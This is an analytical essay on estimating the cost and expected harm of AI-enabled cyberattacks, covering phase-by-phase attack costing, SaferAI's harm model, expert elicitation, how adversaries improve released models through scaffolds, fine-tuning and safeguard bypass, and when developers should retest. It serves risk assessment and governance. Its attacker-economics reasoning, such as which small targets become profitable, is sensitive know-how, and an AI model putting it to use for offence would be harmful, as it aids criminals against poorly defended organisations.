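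V is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *BountyBench* (2025) estimates it from the bounties that companies paid for reports of real flaws. But a bounty measures what the flaw was worth to the software's owner, and a criminal might earn far more from it or nothing at all. Smart contracts are unusual because the program itself holds the money.

An attacker can also use one exploit on many victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Mythos model produced Windows exploits for roughly $2,000 each. These exploits give more control to an attacker who already has some access to a machine. If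 an attacker used one on 1,000 machines, producing it would cost about $2 per machine.

### Costing a whole attack phase by phase

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe Google DeepMind's method for estimating how AI changes the cost of a whole attack. They compare it to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. The method has four stages:

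1. Choose a basket of typical attacks. The researchers examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown flaws.
2. Divide each attack into phases and identify the bottlenecks, where attackers have traditionally needed the most time, money or skill.
3. Test the model on tasks that match those bottlenecks.
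4. Estimate how much the model reduces the cost of each phase, and combine the results into a score.

To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's security experts estimated the work needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They assumed a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

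| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery (getting the code to the target) | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation (using the flaw) | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation (securing lasting access) | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
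| Command and control (directing the code remotely) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

SolarWinds accounts for most of the last row. Without it, the final phase averages 11% of resources and $16,500.

These shares limit how much AI can save by improving one phase. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about 36% less. If it cut both weaponization and reconnaissance to a tenth of their cost, the total would fall by about half, and the remaining phases would become the bottlenecks. A very high score on an exploit benchmark may therefore mean only a modest saving on a complete attack.

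Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far out of date, which solved 11 of 50 private challenges. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection but only 6.25% of those on exploiting flaws. They argue that evaluators have concentrated on exploitation and neglected phases such as evasion, where AI may help attackers sooner.

The method is useful because it estimates the cost of the whole attack, which is what an attacker has to pay. It is weakest at converting test scores into money. The published results are solve rates and a heat map of potential savings, and a 40% solve rate doesn't mean that a phase becomes 40% cheaper. Evaluators could estimate the savings better by timing experts on the same phase with and without the model, since the researchers list completion time as one of their measures. The cost estimates are also based on some of the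 most damaging attacks since 2010, priced at Google salaries, so a small criminal group would probably face different bottlenecks.

### Scarce attackers and small targets

Many organizations are safe mainly because skilled attackers choose other targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees may have weak defenses, but the few people who could carry out an expert attack on it prefer richer victims. Irregular argues that AI weakens this protection by lowering the cost of the steps that need an expert, even if a person still directs the attack.

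Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that many easy attacks never happen because a large-scale attack must be profitable on average, and many feasible attacks aren't. Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of their dog. An attacker who knew the names of customers' dogs could get into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

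In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach, such as spam, from targeted attacks that take effort for each victim. Targeted attackers have to concentrate on people with more than average to steal. An AI agent's costs also grow with the number of targets, because each one requires computing, but they can grow much more slowly than a human expert's. If an expert's time costs $5,000 per target and the average gain is $1,000, the attack loses money on average. If an agent can do the same work for $50, the attack is profitable unless detection and laundering use up the difference.

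Carlini and colleagues make the same argument about software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is easier to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Cheap models could make less popular programs worth attacking too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accordingly models an attacker who maximizes total profit across many victims and doesn't care which ones they are.

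AI may also help attackers earn more from the access they get. Carlini and colleagues ran language models on a public archive of half a million company emails. One model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms. Running the most cost-efficient models on the archive cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would be worthwhile if a password were worth more than 40 cents.

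Irregular's argument about expertise is convincing, but attackers lack other things too. If the main limit is a shortage of money mules or other ways to collect the proceeds, cheaper hacking will produce more break-ins without a matching rise in profitable crime. Small targets are probably most exposed where an attacker can take the money directly and nobody is watching.

### Difficulties that remain

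Token prices change quickly. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and recommends repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts next to dollar costs. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini identified sensitive data more precisely than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth of the price. Models can also become more efficient. CryptoSlate reports that the number of tokens needed per successful smart contract exploit fell by more than 70% in six months.

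However, the best results don't always get cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about four times as much per ExploitGym task as GPT-5.5. An assessor should therefore check, rather than assume, that a newer, cheaper model can achieve the same result.

States often attack for reasons other than profit, such as espionage or sabotage, so V has no obvious dollar value. Carlini and colleagues leave states out of their analysis because states already have the resources they need. Irregular adds that when detection would have serious consequences, the chance of succeeding within a few attempts can matter more than the cost. For a state, an assessor could estimate that chance directly and then check whether the attack fits the specified budget. This would still miss that cheap agents could let an agency with a fixed number of hackers attack more targets.

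Attackers' costs also differ from the evaluator's. A skilled group with its own tools may pay less per attempt, while a novice who can't reproduce the evaluator's scaffold may pay more. Irregular proposes adding a safety margin to allow for better attackers, but nobody has established how large it should be.

An assessor can avoid guessing V by reporting the gain at which an attack would break even, (c + dL)/(p(1 − d)). For the attacker in the earlier example, this was $733. Using a better scaffold to cut the attacker's computing cost from $10 to $1 would lower the figure only to $673, while reducing the chance of detection from 50% to 25% would lower it to $267. Publishing a range like this would let a reader with better information about a particular target judge whether attacking it would be profitable.

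## Turning capability estimates into expected harm

The cost of an attack helps predict whether a particular criminal would attempt it. A company or government deciding whether a model is too dangerous also has to estimate how many criminals would try, how often, and how much damage they would do. A capability score doesn't measure any of these. An agent that solves 60% of a hacking benchmark might do great harm if hundreds of gangs can use it against poorly defended companies, but very little if its only users are experts who could carry out the same attacks without it.

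Most AI companies set limits in terms of capability and add safeguards when a model reaches one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that a company that never estimates harm can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it. Their method estimates harm in dollars per year. An annual total also includes damage that a focus on disasters would miss. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that companies' safety frameworks typically address single large events, whereas cybercrime does its damage through many smaller ones.

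### Four factors and six steps

SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = N × A × P × D

- N is the number of actors, where an actor is a whole gang or agency.
- A is the number of attempts each actor makes per year.
- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- D is the average harm from a success.

D measures the victims' losses, which can be much larger than the attacker's gain. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the average victim loses about $165,000 in ransom (counting the 70% who pay nothing) and $650,000 in recovery costs.

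The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI chose nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.
2. Break each attack into stages. SaferAI uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as initial access (getting in) and lateral movement (spreading through the network). The attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds.
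3. Estimate the four factors for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics and expert review.
4. Choose a benchmark to inform each factor. SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The ransomware scenario shows how the baseline works. A gang of about ten people exploits a flaw in a small company's public web application, then steals and encrypts its data. SaferAI estimates a 60% chance of gaining initial access, 50% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining higher privileges and 65% of moving laterally. The product is 13.7%. Five more tactics, each about 80% to 90% likely to succeed, reduce P to 6.4%. If 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in harm, the expected harm is roughly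 $102 million a year.

Those inputs are rough estimates. To get 10 gangs, the researchers started with an estimated 700 ransomware "affiliates", who carry out attacks with software from larger criminal groups. They assumed that about a third were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies this small, that 40% of that smaller group both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs still left got in by exploiting a flaw. The plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs.

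Ranges like this extend further above the best guess than below it, so multiplying the best guesses would understate the average. SaferAI gives each factor a probability curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the lowest value is 1 gang, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 40, the mean is 13.5 gangs. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual harm.

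The links between benchmark scores and factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each probability depends on the ones feeding into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes such networks to support decisions about risk.

### A small scenario with and without AI

Suppose 20 gangs attack small accounting firms. An attack has three stages: getting in, spreading through the network, and locking the files. All the numbers here are invented.

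| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs (N) | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per gang per year (A) | 50 | 60 |
| Getting in | 25% | 30% |
| Spreading | 40% | 44% |
| Locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Success per attempt (P) | 5% | 6.6% |
| Harm per success (D) | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $20.9 million |

Each of the four factors rises by less than a third, but the total more than doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.32 × 1.1 is about 2.1. An assessor who looked only at P would have expected a 32% increase.

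SaferAI compares the logarithms of these ratios to estimate how much each factor contributed to an increase. Here the better success rate accounts for 38% of the increase, and the extra gangs and extra attempts account for about 25% each.

### What SaferAI's nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they had none. "Best" here means a score of 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from an agent using OpenAI's o3. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected harm was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

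No single factor dominated across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The estimates reflected a belief that gangs would hold back to avoid the police and lacked the infrastructure for many more attacks.

AI appeared to reduce harm in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by leading states. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. One reason for the drop was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the estimates with AI also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. If the low, best and high guesses for the number of gangs are 1, 10 and 40 at baseline and 5, 10 and 15 with AI, the mean drops from 13.5 to 10, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer gangs.

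The ranges were very wide. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentiles for the small-company ransomware scenario, based on estimates from language models used in place of experts.

| | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Success per attempt | 0.4% to 15% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.3 million to $1.8 million | $0.4 million to $1.5 million |
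| Total annual harm | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

For the AI of late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty across the nine scenarios. Better hacking tests would mainly sharpen the estimate of P, so much of this uncertainty would remain.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario, in two rounds with an online discussion in between. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. SaferAI's follow-up post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took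 eight weeks.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI solved harder tasks. This is partly because probabilities, unlike the number of attacks, can't exceed 100%.

Some of the experts' disagreement was a real dispute about what holds criminals back. Several experts thought AI would bring in new gangs by doing the technical work. Others replied that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting accepted by a group. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

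The experts' ranges were also not a reliable guide to their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's would be sensible to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated the experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% off. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the quantities are multiplied together, these differences compound. If the number of gangs, the attempts and the damage were each half the human figure,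 the total would be an eighth of the human total. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help less. The finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios therefore depends mostly on estimates that may be too low and too confident.

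*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with simulated panels giving well-calibrated judgments in line with human experts' in minutes instead of months. That speed helps when companies release new models every few weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to use simulated experts for the probabilities and human experts for the quantities, where SaferAI found the largest errors.

### Putting an adapted agent into the model

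SaferAI's input is a published benchmark score, which may be lower than the score an adversary could get from the same model. A better input would be a range of scores measured for a stated adversary and budget.

One extra solved task can change the input to the risk model because of how the researchers convert benchmark results. They ranked BountyBench's 47 tasks by difficulty. The o3 agent had solved five, whose ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. If an adversary's improvements let the agent also solve the task ranked 30th, the total would be 143 and the agent would count as solving the 16 easiest. That would move it up to the next difficulty level for which SaferAI had estimates. The input would not change again until the total reached 496, so a lot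 of further improvement would have no effect on the model's results.

In the accounting-firm scenario, suppose the AI's published score is 40%. Evaluators then spend $1,000 improving the agent, as a gang might, and get 55% with one method and 70% with the best one. The experts estimate the factors again for both scores.

| Factor | Published score (40%) | Adapted, low (55%) | Adapted, high (70%) |
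|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| Getting in | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Spreading | 44% | 44% | 48% |
| Locking the files | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $220,000 | $220,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $20.9 million | $29.4 million | $58.3 million |

Without AI, the gangs caused $10 million of harm a year. The published score implies that AI adds $10.9 million to that, but the adapted scores imply that it adds $19.4 million to $48.3 million.

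The chance of getting in rises the most, because the gang can practice on its own copy of the firm's software. When the gang spreads through a live network, each attempt can change the network, so it can't count on retrying from the same starting point. A score that allows ten attempts at the same task would therefore overstate the chance of success there. The experts also need to know how many attempts a score allows. If they think it allows only one, they may add their own allowance for retries and count retries twice.

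Not every gang will manage the adaptation. SaferAI's network can account for this by taking a mix of capability levels as its input. If a quarter of the gangs reach 70% and the rest stay at 40%, expected harm is about $30 million.

Safeguards reduce expected harm. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and suggest that a later version could multiply the added harm by the probability that attackers get this access. If only half the gangs could get past the safeguards, AI would add half as much harm.

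The mapping also can't reflect further improvement once an agent solves every task. Cybench may already be close to that point, since Claude Opus 4.8 passed most of the tasks in Dreadnode's tests.

### Whether the numbers can support decisions

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. They haven't yet tested the models against records of real attacks.

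The weakest part of the estimate is the link from benchmark to attack. SaferAI uses Cybench to estimate ransom payments, reasoning that performance on its cryptography tasks gives some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files. The researchers concede that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either of the benchmarks they used. Some experts also said the task they were given wasn't relevant to the stage of the attack they had to estimate.

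A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts its whole approach of multiplying four factors, which he thinks leaves out the things most likely to change the answer. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will launch many more of them. As losses mount, defenders will spend more on security, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. He would instead show experts everything known about a new model and ask them directly how much annual damage to expect.

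These omissions can make the estimate too low or too high. SaferAI treats the factors as independent, which underestimates harm if the number of attacks and their success rate rise together. Suppose a year with 500 attacks and a 2.5% success rate is as likely as one with 1,500 attacks and a 7.5% rate. Multiplying the averages gives 50 successes, but the true average is 62.5. Leaving out defenders' responses could make the estimate too high. In the accounting-firm scenario, if better patching brought the chance of getting in back down from 45% to 25%, expected harm would fall from $58.3 million to $32.4 million.

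SaferAI's researchers accept that the method's biggest drawback is probably that it leaves out how attackers and defenders would react. They reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer one broad question may be imagining different scenarios. Separate estimates also show where people disagree. If one expert predicts $20 million of harm and another $200 million, neither can easily tell why, but if they find that they disagree only about the number of gangs, they know what to investigate.

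The commenter answers that experts may agree on every factor and still reject the total, which would mean they reject the way the model combines the factors. This is a good reason to ask experts to estimate the total as well. SaferAI says it would like to do both and use the direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones, but hasn't had the time or money.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses both methods. It covers worms that spread by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. These worms depend on "elite exploits", which give an attacker control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each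 working alone for three months, to develop such an exploit.

Their factor-based model implied that expected damage from the first such worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Direct estimates suggested that the risk would rise three- to fivefold. The two methods broadly agree on the scale, but they aren't independent, because the respondents had read an early version of the report. The survey was also small, with 17 to 21 people in each wave.

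The respondents mostly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about the factors behind it, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. This supports SaferAI's case for asking about each factor, because the remedy depends on the answers. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, so safeguards would do little if states were the main danger.

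Estimates of harm given a capability may also stay valid longer than forecasts of when the capability will arrive. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Mythos model is much better than earlier models at developing exploits.

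Researchers have used direct estimates in biology too. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several stated capabilities. Expected deaths would then rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. This figure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which stage of an attack AI would make easier.

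SaferAI compares its work to the first major attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents, a study the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked the study's figures, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with such events. A model can therefore identify neglected dangers even if its overall risk estimates are poor. The precedent is less encouraging for modeling attackers, who, unlike reactor parts, change their methods in response to defenses.

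Data on real attacks could replace some of the guesses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted attacks that Anthropic had investigated by ATT&CK tactic, which is the form SaferAI's models need. They also question whether technical sophistication is a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is, which is a problem for scenarios that classify attackers mainly by skill and resources.

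Researchers can also measure P directly in an uplift study, which compares people's results with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, done for RAND. Murray and colleagues point out that these studies are expensive, can't realistically include a leading state's hackers, and cover only AI systems that already exist. Researchers would also still have to estimate the number of gangs and the frequency of attacks from crime data.

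## Deciding when to repeat the assessment and how to act on it

An estimate of expected harm goes out of date when its inputs change. In the accounting-firm example, the gang's chance of getting in depended on what one model could do with a particular scaffold, at a particular price, against software the gang could practice on. All of these can change while the model's weights stay the same.

### What changes while the model stays the same

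In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training run and calculated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most techniques improved the model as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

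Those figures are now mainly historical, because developers build many of the same techniques into their models before release. But researchers still find large gains on fixed models. Fan and colleagues did so with an agent that rewrites itself, and Kang and colleagues by keeping a model from stopping early. A release-day test with a simple scaffold would have missed both gains.

An assessor doesn't have to redo everything after each change. The table gives the cheapest reasonable update for the most common ones.

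| What changes | Effect on the estimate | Cheapest update |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a better scaffold | Less skilled adversaries can do more | Rerun the same model and tasks with the new scaffold |
| Computing gets cheaper | The same budget buys more tokens or attempts | Read the existing success curve at a larger budget, if it extends that far |
| New training data appears | Retraining may add more | Repeat the fine-tuning test |
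| The developer loosens access, or someone finds a way past the safeguards | More methods become available to the adversary | Add the results for those methods |
| Targets change | Old flaws disappear and new ones appear | Replace the affected tasks |
| Rival models catch up | Marginal risk falls, but the adversary is no weaker | Rerun the baseline |

Some changes, such as patching, lower the estimate. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). A score based on last year's flaws overstates the danger to organizations that have installed the patches, but not to the many that haven't.

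### How fast estimates age

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

The newer estimate doesn't depend on any one model, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks. The tasks are the weaker point, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and estimated the times for the rest, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

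Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't measure by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

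Results on the cyber ranges show the same acceleration. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". An earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favor about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a range that no model had finished before. Epoch AI thinks the public disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 partly because people had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. A model can change while its name stays the same, so an estimate should name the exact version.

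By December, both Astra models could reliably solve Zero Energy, the much harder range that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI released the two models about eleven weeks apart. An assessor who used the cost for GPT-6 Astra, the September model, to estimate what attackers would pay in late November would have overestimated it by a factor of about 2.6.

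The setting favored the attacker because the safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. However, the models built and repaired their own tools during the attack, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. If that becomes common, an adversary will need less skill at building scaffolds.

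Abilities also improve at different speeds. In Irregular's tests on short challenges, the average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, but the rate in evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. A doubling time measured on hacking tasks in general would overstate recent progress in evasion. This matters because the chance of detection can affect an attacker's profit far more than the price of computing does.

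### What should trigger a new test

The simplest rule is to retest at fixed intervals. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Risk Reports cover threats and safeguards as well as capabilities. The policy has also changed quickly, with Anthropic amending it four more times by July.

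METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, combines scheduled assessments with ones triggered by specific events. It draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, with some details added by METR. The developer runs light, possibly automated tests at each doubling of effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms), after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more people access to it. The developer carries out a full assessment before release and after any material change, and repeats it at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

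One exception to the six-month rule applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) haven't changed since the developer last reported to the EU's AI Office. Having the same weights and product features as before isn't enough to qualify a model, because outsiders may have learned to get much more out of it in the meantime. The template partly addresses this problem by also requiring a full assessment when the assumptions behind an earlier decision change. But that requirement only helps if the developer notices the change, so someone should rerun at least a small test before claiming the exception.

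Google DeepMind ties the timing of its tests to a model's score. Version 2.0 of its framework sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, so that a model triggers the alert before it could reach the critical level between tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) still described these early-warning tests as the core of its process. The current version of the framework, 3.1, adds a set of "tracked" capability levels.

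OpenAI relies more on events and frequent automated tests. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges, and says that models can now improve without a major new training run. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses |
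|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Gradual outside changes that nobody reports | A jump soon after a test |
| Compute or training trigger | The developer's own improvements | Better outside scaffolds and cheaper computing |
| Capability trigger | Jumps from any cause, if someone keeps running the test | Skills the test doesn't cover, and growth above its maximum score |
| Event trigger, such as an incident or wider access | Changes in how people use the model | Misuse that nobody detects |

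A fixed interval works best as the longest allowed gap between tests, with the triggers bringing the next test forward. Developers have reasons not to commit firmly to this. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, so a precise promise to retest carries more legal risk than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for significant actions. OpenAI's separate governance framework (2026) explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

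A retest also achieves little if nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This is a serious argument against unconditional pauses, but a much weaker one against retesting or publishing the results, since neither gives rivals much of an advantage.

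### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the score that makes a developer act and the score it considers dangerous. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. A measured growth rate gives a way to calculate one:

alert level = H / 2^((T + R) / D)

- H is the dangerous level, measured as the length of task the model can complete.
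- T is the number of months between tests.
- R is the number of months the developer needs to respond.
- D is the doubling time in months.

One possible value for H is eight hours, based on METR's template. Its example of a cyber risk tier is a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. With six months between tests, one month to respond and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, task length could grow by a factor of 2^(7/4.7), or 2.8, before the developer had finished responding. The alert should therefore go off when task length reaches 8/2.8, or about 2.8 hours.

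AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling time at 80% reliability, so this assumes that the doubling time is the same at 50% reliability. In November 2025, AISI had found the same doubling time at both levels.

The last column of the table allows for a model that arrives 7 months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimates Mythos Preview did. This adjustment is rough because Epoch AI and AISI used different measures.

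| Months between tests | Alert level, 8-month doubling | Alert level, 4.7-month doubling | 4.7-month doubling plus a 7-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 6 | 4.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.0 hour |
| 12 | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 25 minutes |

A 3.5-hour model tested every six months would have been below the alert level under AISI's November estimate but above it under the February one. Testing it every three months would put it below the alert level again. Frequent testing therefore lets a developer use a smaller margin, but it does much less to protect against a sudden jump.

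Reaching the alert level should start the work that takes time, such as a full assessment and the safeguards for the next tier, but it doesn't have to stop a release. For the eight-hour tier, METR's template lists security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights, and identity checks for customers who want the most advanced hacking abilities.

AISI's doubling time describes the best models available at each date, so a developer can use it to judge whether its next model could cross the threshold before the next test. It's the wrong rate for a single existing model. What an adversary can get out of that model grows through scaffolds, cheaper computing and retraining, and an assessor has to measure that growth by retesting the model with current methods.

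Suppose those retests show that the length of task a fixed model can complete grows by a third every six months. Over two years it would grow by a factor of (4/3)^4, or about 3.2. A developer who publishes weights can't withdraw them, so the margin has to last as long as people will use the model. If that is two years, the developer should release the weights only if the model scores below about 2.5 hours. The growth rate here is invented, and a measured one would be among the most useful numbers an evaluator could publish.

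The strongest closed models already exceed an eight-hour limit, so a margin below it is useful mainly for smaller and open-weight models. For the strongest models, developers need a higher limit and longer tasks to test whether models reach it.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

If an adversary improves a released model and then uses it in an attack, the developer may say that the dangerous version wasn't its product. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have settled this partly by the amount of computing used. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer would have owed reasonable care for fine-tuned copies too, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, in which case the result would have counted as a new model.

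Wei and colleagues' 8 GPU-hours amount to at most about 3 × 10^19 operations, a millionth of that. Even OpenAI's adversary, spending seven figures, would have fallen below the $10 million threshold. The developer of any original model large enough for the bill to cover would therefore have remained responsible for nearly all the kinds of modification that evaluators test. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act instead use a proportion, and someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

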